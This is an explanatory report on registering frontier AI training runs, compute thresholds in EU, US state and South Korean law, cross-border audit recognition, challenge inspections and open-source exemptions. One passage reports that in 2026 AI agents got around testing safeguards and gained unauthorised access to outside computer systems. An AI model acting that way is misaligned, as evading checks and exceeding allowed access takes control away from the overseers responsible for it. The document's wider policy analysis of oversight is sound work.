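# Registering frontier AI training runs and recognising safety audits across borders

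## What registration, mutual recognition and challenge inspection mean

Policy researchers, most of them writing since 2023, have proposed registration, mutual recognition and challenge inspection for overseeing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Registration means that a developer files prescribed facts about a model, or the computation that produces it, with a public authority. Mutual recognition is an agreement under which each state accepts safety audits by bodies that the other states have approved. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by another party to an agreement.

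The proposals start from the practical difficulty that each government sees only part of a company's AI work. A company can have its headquarters in one country, train its model on rented computers in two others, and sell access online to customers in dozens more. The countries hosting the computers see large buildings with large electricity supplies, the home government sees what the company has to report, and a country whose citizens use the model may see little more than a website. Trager, Kreps and Harack conclude in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that national and regional rules will not be enough, because the harms cross borders and the supply chains run through many countries. Governments have had trouble seeing even what happens at home. In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly observed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*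 that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about existing models.

### From training run to product

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a program adjusts automatically as it works through training data. Engineers design that process but do not write the model's behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights and notes that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. For a language model, the longest stage of training has usually been pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, use tools or work through long problems. The term "training run" covers all these stages.

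The computation runs on AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which have heavy power and cooling equipment. The total computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary step of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as its predecessor GPT-2. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025.

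This physical bulk explains why so many proposals begin with computing power, or compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that outsiders can detect, count and withhold compute, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. None of that holds for data or algorithms, which people copy easily. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, is therefore the common way to identify frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Belfield acknowledges that the case for building oversight on compute would weaken considerably if capability stopped depending on large concentrations of chips, either because algorithms improved or because developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

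Deployment follows training and means making the model available for use. The users may be paying customers or the developer's own staff. If only staff use the model, people outside the company may not know it exists. Developers keep retraining deployed models and changing the software around them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and no authority can recall the copies.

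### Filing and permission

Registration requires a developer to give an authority information, while licensing bars the developer from acting until the authority approves. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), European chemicals law uses both. Suppliers must register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and they also need special authorisation for substances of high concern. For AI, the paper proposes only registration, through a national database to which developers would report mostly existing information before public deployment. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a mandatory safety standard.

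In practice, the line between registration and licensing is blurred. Hadfield and colleagues present their registry as a simple filing system, separate from licensing, but they would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and they would let the authority remove a developer who files deceptive information. A company that can lose its registration, and its customers with it, is in a similar position to a licence holder. Registration still differs from licensing because the authority does not have to judge the model safe before accepting the filing.

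Proposals also differ on when registration should happen. McKernon and colleagues would require it before deployment, by which time the model is already finished. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a notice given before training begins, which the company renting out the chips would check before granting access. Belfield expects such notices to grow into risk assessments and eventually into prior approval, of the kind regulators already give for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Opponents of licensing may therefore have grounds to oppose registration too, as the first step towards it. Supporters of registration can reply that a government will write worse rules of any kind if it doesn't know who is training which models.

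### Tests, audits and the bodies behind them

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Evaluations are useful but somewhat unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's results considerably, and that the British government's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

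An audit covers much more than an evaluation of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous third-party checking, with deep access to non-public information, of the company's safety and security claims and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. If an evaluation shows that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an auditor would also want to know whether customers get the same version, whether a thief could copy the weights, and whether managers overrode the safety staff to meet a launch date. Finding out takes documents, chip allocation records and interviews. The paper uses "verification" for confirming a single fact, such as a reported FLOP figure, which can be part of an audit but is not an audit by itself.

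A certificate states that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authority's formal confirmation that an auditor is competent and independent enough for a defined kind of audit. Accreditation exists because certification can go wrong. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of programmes whose symbol does not correspond to real practice, and of programmes that companies follow faithfully without achieving the stated goal. Confusingly, some proposals would also certify whole countries, judging whether a state's rules and enforcement are good enough.

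Mutual recognition relies on accreditation. A regulator in Brazil cannot tell whether an audit firm in Japan is any good, but it may know and trust the Japanese authority that approved the firm. Under equivalence, by contrast, one state decides that another's rules achieve the same result as its own, so a developer who meets the foreign rules counts as meeting the domestic ones. A state can grant equivalence on its own and get nothing in return.

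### Inspections, routine and on challenge

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a site that its owner or government has already declared and check whether the declaration is true. A challenge inspection starts from another party's suspicion, and the site may be undeclared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of place inspectors might visit: data centres, chip factories, and the offices of AI developers, where they could interview staff and read training records. All these visits need the host state's consent, whereas other states can study satellite images or customs data without asking. A challenge procedure tries to obtain that consent in advance by having each state agree, when it joins, to visits at times it has not chosen.

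Whether inspection is ready to use depends on what the inspectors have to establish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes much labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Brundage and colleagues consider their highest level of assurance, which includes short-notice inspections, not yet feasible. The two judgements are compatible because inspectors can already count the chips in a building, but it is much harder to rule out that a determined government has deceived them about what those chips had computed.

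Inspection also exposes secrets. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal strategically sensitive information. The usual response is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the inspected party shields everything unrelated to it.

### One developer under the scheme

Suppose a company in country A plans a training run above the agreed threshold, in a data centre in country B. It registers the run by sending its own government a notice with the site, the dates and the expected compute, and the data-centre operator confirms that the notice exists before switching on the chips. When the model is nearly finished, an auditor accredited in country A examines the model, the company's security and its safety decisions, and writes a report. The company also wants to sell in country C. Under mutual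 recognition, the regulator there confirms the auditor's accreditation, reads a version of the report without the trade secrets, and accepts it without repeating the work. A year later, analysts in country C notice a warehouse in country B that draws far more electricity than its stated purpose could explain, and customs records show undeclared chips arriving there. Country C takes this evidence to the body that administers the agreement and requests a challenge inspection. The inspectors arrive at short notice, count the chips, compare the machine logs with the company's filings and question the technicians. Managed-access rules let the staff cover customer data and design documents beforehand. The inspectors may find that the warehouse is serving an existing model to ordinary customers. If they find an unregistered run instead, the member states have to decide what to do about it.

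### Where the ideas come from

The scheme's inspections are modelled on arms control, where states declare what they hold and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the agency combines accounts of declared material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The best-known form of challenge inspection comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

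The audit half comes from conformity assessment (checking products against a written standard before sale) and from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. That board already coordinates with audit regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions.

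People began to apply these models to frontier AI in earnest in 2023. That spring three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how, within a year, the search for one institution had given way to an expectation of several overlapping ones. The main proposals differ mostly in how much power they would give to an authority:

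- Hadfield and colleagues proposed confidential national registries in July 2023, and McKernon and colleagues worked out the design in 2024.
- Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, whose members would refuse imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified ones.
- Belfield would add an International AI Agency to monitor domestic rules, and a chip agreement on the lines of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that only compliant states could import the most advanced chips.
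- Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with mandatory audits above a compute threshold, under a network of government AI safety institutes that could pause development.
- Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest: a coalition under American and Chinese leadership would prohibit large training runs, approve and monitor medium-sized ones, and use challenge inspections among other means of locating chips.

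Interest rose again in 2026 after AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. In September, more than 20 leaders cited such events when they urged UN members to explore an institution for standards and verification, the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

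### What is law and what is only proposed

As of late 2026, the duty to report has the firmest legal basis. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including a duty to notify the European Commission. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting to the federal government above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and other states have since passed their own laws. No international register connects these national and regional duties.

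Auditing is further behind. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions legislation or initiatives in the EU, the United States and China under which oversight bodies conduct audits, but adds that these depend on self-reporting by developers, which cannot replace outside checks. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside assessors with access to non-public information usually work under private contracts, and that the developer can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what is made public. An accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers was still one of their recommendations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which compared 24 countries using public information up to the end of August, found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

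Voluntary commitments partly fill the gap. In the most recent, on 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text supporting independent assessments. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

The cross-border parts are still only proposals. No known treaty requires a state to accept another state's audit of a frontier model, and none gives anyone the right to inspect a suspected training site at short notice. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement, but they say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

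## Which training runs would have to be registered

A register of training runs needs a rule developers can use to determine, ideally before training starts, whether they have to file. No treaty contains such a rule, but several national and state laws set compute thresholds, and an international register would probably draw on them. These thresholds differ in what they count and which developers they cover, and all of them will need revising as training methods change.

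### Estimating the compute of a run

A developer can work out the total from the model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

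training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these models the calculation includes only that fraction.

A data-centre operator who knows nothing about the model can make a different estimate, from the hardware:

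training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they reach only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, roughly that of an H100, together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 such chips, the same run takes about eight years.

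The hardware formula also shows roughly how much it costs to reach a threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, a company needs about 8,000 of these chips, which would cost about $250 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year takes about 800 chips and $25 million, which far more organisations could afford.

The design formula leaves out crashed runs. It also suits reinforcement learning badly, because a model that learns by trial and reward uses extra compute to produce its attempts. The hardware formula depends on a utilisation figure that outsiders have to guess, and it assumes that all the chips worked on one run throughout. Both estimates can be used to distinguish a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26, but they are of little use for deciding whether a run ended at 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26.

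### The thresholds in existing law

| Law | Training compute | Further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, and the Commission can also classify models by capability | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | For most duties, company revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | For most duties, company revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
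| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties, a company size test | Enacted |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and potential for widespread, significant effects | In force since 22 January 2026 |

These thresholds count a total number of operations. Even specialist commentary sometimes gives them "per second", which would be a speed.

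In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that the EU presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", the category that carries the extra obligations. The Commission can also put a model in that category because of its capabilities. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a definite way to choose which models to examine.

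The American laws share one definition of a frontier model. California's statute, as reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines it as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording, as does Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its version before final passage. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted Illinois law keeps the 10^26 threshold.

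A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of California's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue tests. A company that meets only the compute test still has to publish some basic facts when it deploys a frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

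New York adopted this design only when it amended its law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version covered models above 10^26 operations that had also cost more than 100 million dollars in compute, and it identified large developers by their compute spending. It also covered any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, removed the cost test and the distillation clause.

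South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect together, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry's notice on the decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A system that meets the threshold is covered only if it also represents the state of the art and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

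The same run can therefore have different consequences in different places. Suppose a start-up with investors but hardly any sales trains a leading model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it worldwide. Europe's extra obligations would apply, and so would South Korea's if the model's potential effects are high enough under the ministry's guidelines. Most of California's statute would not apply until the company's revenue grows.

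Developers rarely publish their training compute, so counts of models above each threshold rely on outside estimates. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% intervals). Both the count and the forecasts predate the models released in 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* gives no number for South Korea but expects the country's technical criteria to cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

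### What counts towards the total

The American statutes count the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore cross the compute threshold months after pretraining ends. Coverage can also start before a model reaches the threshold, because California and New York define a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much compute.

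When legislators first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining accounted for about 99% of a model's total training compute, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of later training stages at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow.

Whether a model counts as a frontier model can depend on whether the total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same model. A recital in the EU AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. The American definition does not mention it. Suppose a developer trains a model of 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model then writes 3 trillion tokens of worked problems, at about two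 operations per parameter per token, and the developer trains it on them. The extra training adds 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. Writing the problems took another 0.3 × 10^25. If that counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions of this sort. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so regulators have to decide whether the repeated stretch counts twice. They also have to decide whether to count compute spent on experimental techniques that bring no gain in capability. If models come to learn continuously while in use, counting all of that compute would make the total very large, but leaving it out might miss important changes to the weights. A model might also discover a more efficient design for its successor, which would then need too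 little compute to reach the threshold.

The American definition also does not specify numerical precision. Chips can calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers, but an operation on a four-bit number counts the same as one on a sixteen-bit number.

All of these questions can be answered, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, but they worry that each American state will answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and not in another despite near-identical statutes. The problem would be worse between countries, where two governments could read the same machine logs and disagree about whether a run should have been registered. Any agreement would have to include a common counting rule with worked examples.

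### The case for compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and the criteria it sets for this make a good checklist for any trigger. Developers should be able to tell early, if possible before training, whether the law covers them. The test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders. Compute does well on all of these criteria. Before a run starts, a developer knows the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips it has booked, and the company renting out the chips knows some of this too.

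Small developers have no compliance costs under such a rule. A firm with 1,000 chips can see from the arithmetic above that it won't reach 10^26 FLOP this decade, so it doesn't need a lawyer or a safety evaluation to establish that it is exempt.

Compute has also helped predict capability. Caputo points to the scaling laws, which relate the compute and data used in pretraining to how well the resulting model predicts text. These laws let companies, and in principle regulators, forecast roughly how good the next model would be. Since only a few rich companies could afford to scale up, governments could concentrate on them and leave everyone else alone.

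### How closely compute tracks capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan found no evidence in the technical literature that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP in particular. California's legislators had used that threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way of covering the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to rough proxies, which the law uses all the time, but they think this one is getting worse.

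Their main example was OpenAI's o1, which came out in the same month as the veto. It was trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more computing time for each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly stayed below the threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A threshold on training compute does not measure what a model gains from extra computation during use. Adding that computation to the total would not help, because a mediocre model with millions of users would soon pass the threshold.

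Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. The new model inherits much of the stronger model's ability, but only the compute for its own modest training is counted. New York's original bill covered distilled models directly. That would have required tracing the source of a model's training data, which is hard to do from outside. Small models can also work together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of them running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

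Distributed training poses a different problem from these, though critics often mention them together. Spreading a run over ten sites doesn't change whether it must be registered, because the run still uses about the same number of operations. It does make the developer's declarations harder to check, because each site looks unremarkable to an outsider.

Any numerical threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, either by training a little less or by classifying some of the computation as something other than training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by investigating how companies account for their training computation, which they think would burden both sides considerably and improve safety little.

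Missing a small model does less damage to a register if the model's developer is registered for other runs. OpenAI made o1-mini, but it also trains very large models, so a register with a compute threshold would still have included the company and its biggest runs. The authority could then have asked about the small model. A developer that reaches dangerous capabilities without ever making a large run is a more serious gap. Caputo thought in January 2025 that such developers might become common because of press reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing diminishing returns, though he acknowledged that others disputed those reports. If he is right, governments can no longer count on knowing the few companies that matter.

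### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it leaves out newer reasoning techniques, but it is still a reasonable basis for an example.

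Consider a capability that takes exactly 10^26 FLOP to reach today. Three years from now, the requirement would look like this:

| Compute needed halves every | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10^23 | 20 days |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16 months |

On the central estimate, a capability that would have taken 1,000 chips eight years to train takes them four months, and the developer no longer has to notify anyone under either the American or the European threshold. The tenfold difference between the two thresholds equals about 27 months of progress on the same estimate, with an interval of 17 to 47 months. A state that chooses the lower threshold therefore delays the same problem by perhaps two years.

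A fixed threshold can miss an efficient newcomer and still become too low to single out the leading models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, and models that nobody would still call frontier models pass the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the current thresholds are more likely to become too low than too high. They expect the most powerful models to stay above any threshold set today, but they also expect a growing number of ordinary models to exceed it and take up the time of a regulator with few technical staff.

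California's *SB 1047* tried to address the second problem by adding a cost test. A model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and also cost more than 100 million dollars in compute, at average cloud prices when training began. With the chips from the earlier example, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. At 2 dollars an hour, it costs 139 million dollars and is covered. If the rental price falls to 1.40 dollars, the same run costs 97 million dollars and is no longer covered. The cost test keeps ordinary models out as prices fall, but it also lets developers use more compute without being covered, even as each unit of compute achieves more.

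### Other ways of deciding who registers

The most direct alternative is to base registration on what a model can do. The European Commission can already classify models by their capabilities, which allows it to cover a small but dangerous model. But capability comes too late to be the main trigger for registration, because a developer cannot evaluate a model it has not trained yet. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if the law applies only once a dangerous capability is found, companies will have a reason not to look for one.

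Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than to individual training runs. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than a billion dollars on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law regulates many banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too fast for rules about each product. The list of companies at the frontier, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at five to ten in the United States, also changes more slowly than the list of models. Rules for companies can also address risks unrelated to the size of a training run, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

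A company's revenue is easy to look up, but it reflects last year's sales. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing falls outside the 500-million-dollar revenue test, however large its next training run, and the test hardly fits a government laboratory at all. The California legislature acknowledged part of this gap when it wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. Spending is a better measure of what a company is about to do, though it can still miss a breakthrough made on a small budget.

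A list of companies is also a poor substitute for a list of runs. The RAISE Act requires every large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. It doesn't have to cover individual training runs, although the responsible office may require more information. The state therefore knows whom to contact, but another country couldn't learn from the statement what a particular data centre was doing.

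Legislators can join triggers with "and" or "or". South Korea requires all of its conditions to be met, and California applies most duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Using "and" keeps the burden low, but a developer that fails any one test escapes the rule. With "or", either a large run or a large budget would bring a developer in, so the rule would catch more of the cases that matter, along with many that do not. Including too many developers could be an expensive mistake for licensing or mandatory audits, but for registration it mostly means extra paperwork. That argues for a wide registration rule, provided that the form is short and ordinary open-source work stays outside.

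Whatever the trigger for registration, someone has to keep it up to date. California's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. New York's office will recommend updates in a yearly report from 2028. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute figure from 2027. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but it needs staff who understand the technology well enough to choose a better number. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even regular, expert updates would help much if training compute keeps becoming less closely related to capability. In an international agreement, the members would have to give this power to a common body or negotiate every change, and a state whose companies train just below the threshold would have an interest in keeping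 it there.

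## Keeping ordinary open-source work outside the scheme

Open-source developers publish code or models for anyone to use, change and pass on. Most of them use a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier company needs, so a register can leave them out and still list every frontier run. Public debate is confused because people use "open-source AI" to mean four activities with very different risks.

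### Code, fine-tuning, small models and frontier weights

Publishing a library for training models does not itself train a model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples, to suit it to a task such as answering questions about tax law. Universities, non-profit groups and companies all train small models from scratch, which takes a large body of data and a cluster of chips. Only the few organisations that can afford to train a frontier model have frontier weights to release.

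The main rules treat these activities differently. The last column shows the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has much lower thresholds than any law in force.

| Activity | EU rules for general-purpose models | American state laws | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing code and tools | No duties | No duties | Restricted if it would significantly improve general-purpose training |
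| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | Duties above about a third of the original compute | No duties at ordinary scale | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^23 |
| Training a small model from scratch | Basic duties above about 10^23 FLOP, fewer for open-source models | No duties | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 |
| Releasing frontier weights | Full duties above 10^25 FLOP | Most duties only if the developer also meets the revenue test | Training such a model is already banned |

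### A worked example

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At 40% utilisation and 2 dollars per chip-hour, that costs about a million dollars on H100-class chips. Someone who then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens uses 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which takes about 33 hours on a single chip and costs less than 70 dollars.

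| Threshold | FLOP | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 72 times above | 200 times below |
| EU criterion for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 7 times above | 2,000 times below |
| EU criterion for a modifier, one third of the original compute | 2.4 × 10^23 | Does not apply | 5,000 times below |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 14 times below | 200,000 times below |
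| American and South Korean thresholds | 10^26 | 140 times below | 2 million times below |

The two middle European figures come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act but do not bind developers. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It had proposed a different compute figure during its consultation, but changed it because its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. The 8-billion-parameter model is well above this threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201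 models above it and another 126 that may be.

The person who fine-tunes the model is in a much easier position. Under the guidelines, a modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would take 5 trillion tokens and about 330,000 dollars. The Commission reasons that a change of this size makes the model significantly different, and that the original provider could not have foreseen how it would change the systemic risk. It leaves smaller modifications to the original provider's risk assessment, though even a cheap fine-tune can affect safety by changing which requests a model refuses.

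A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lower figure corresponds to about 700 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion if the original compute is known or can be estimated. Developers who publish their training compute therefore reduce the legal risk for people who modify their models.

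The one-third criterion works less well for very large models. If the original took 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier could use 3 × 10^25, three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and still stay below a third. The Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed significantly. A treaty would do better to explicitly require registration from any modifier whose own run exceeds the ordinary registration threshold.

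### The European open-source exemption

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the Act as of 27 July 2026, shows that open-source providers are exempt from the documentation and information duties. Another article exempts them from appointing a representative.

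To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It also rules out charging for access, offering the model only on the developer's own website with advertising, and collecting personal data in return for access, except data strictly needed for security. The developer may still sell optional support, verify users' identities for safety reasons and impose proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

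The open-source exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, because published weights do not necessarily reveal what data went into them. The trainer of the 8-billion-parameter model must therefore produce both, even with a fully open licence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. The Commission did not name the recipients of that month's requests, though Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies.

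The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission bases the exemption on the value of open models to research and on the transparency that publication brings, but neither reason has much bearing on whether a very capable model could help someone attack a power grid. Publishing the architecture also does not fulfil the extra duties, such as testing the model against misuse and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue in that notice that its model lacks the capabilities presumed of models that meet the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end.

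### The American exemption by size

American state laws use compute and revenue thresholds to exempt small developers. Their definition of a frontier model does not mention licences, so the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model only has to confirm that its training compute is below 10^26 FLOP, not whether its terms of use count as open source. This is a considerable advantage for a volunteer project.

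The revenue test also exempts well-funded non-profits from most duties, however large the open-weight models they train. Compute alone is the better test for a register of training runs, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs on the order of 100 million dollars, and any developer that can pay for one can handle the registration paperwork.

### Open weights near the frontier

Scher and colleagues estimate that two of the leading open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, and describe both as near the frontier. Both figures are below the European threshold and far below the American one. The same paper estimates that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up after an American pause. This estimate for companies is also a rough guide to how far open models lag, because DeepSeek and other Chinese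 developers publish their weights.

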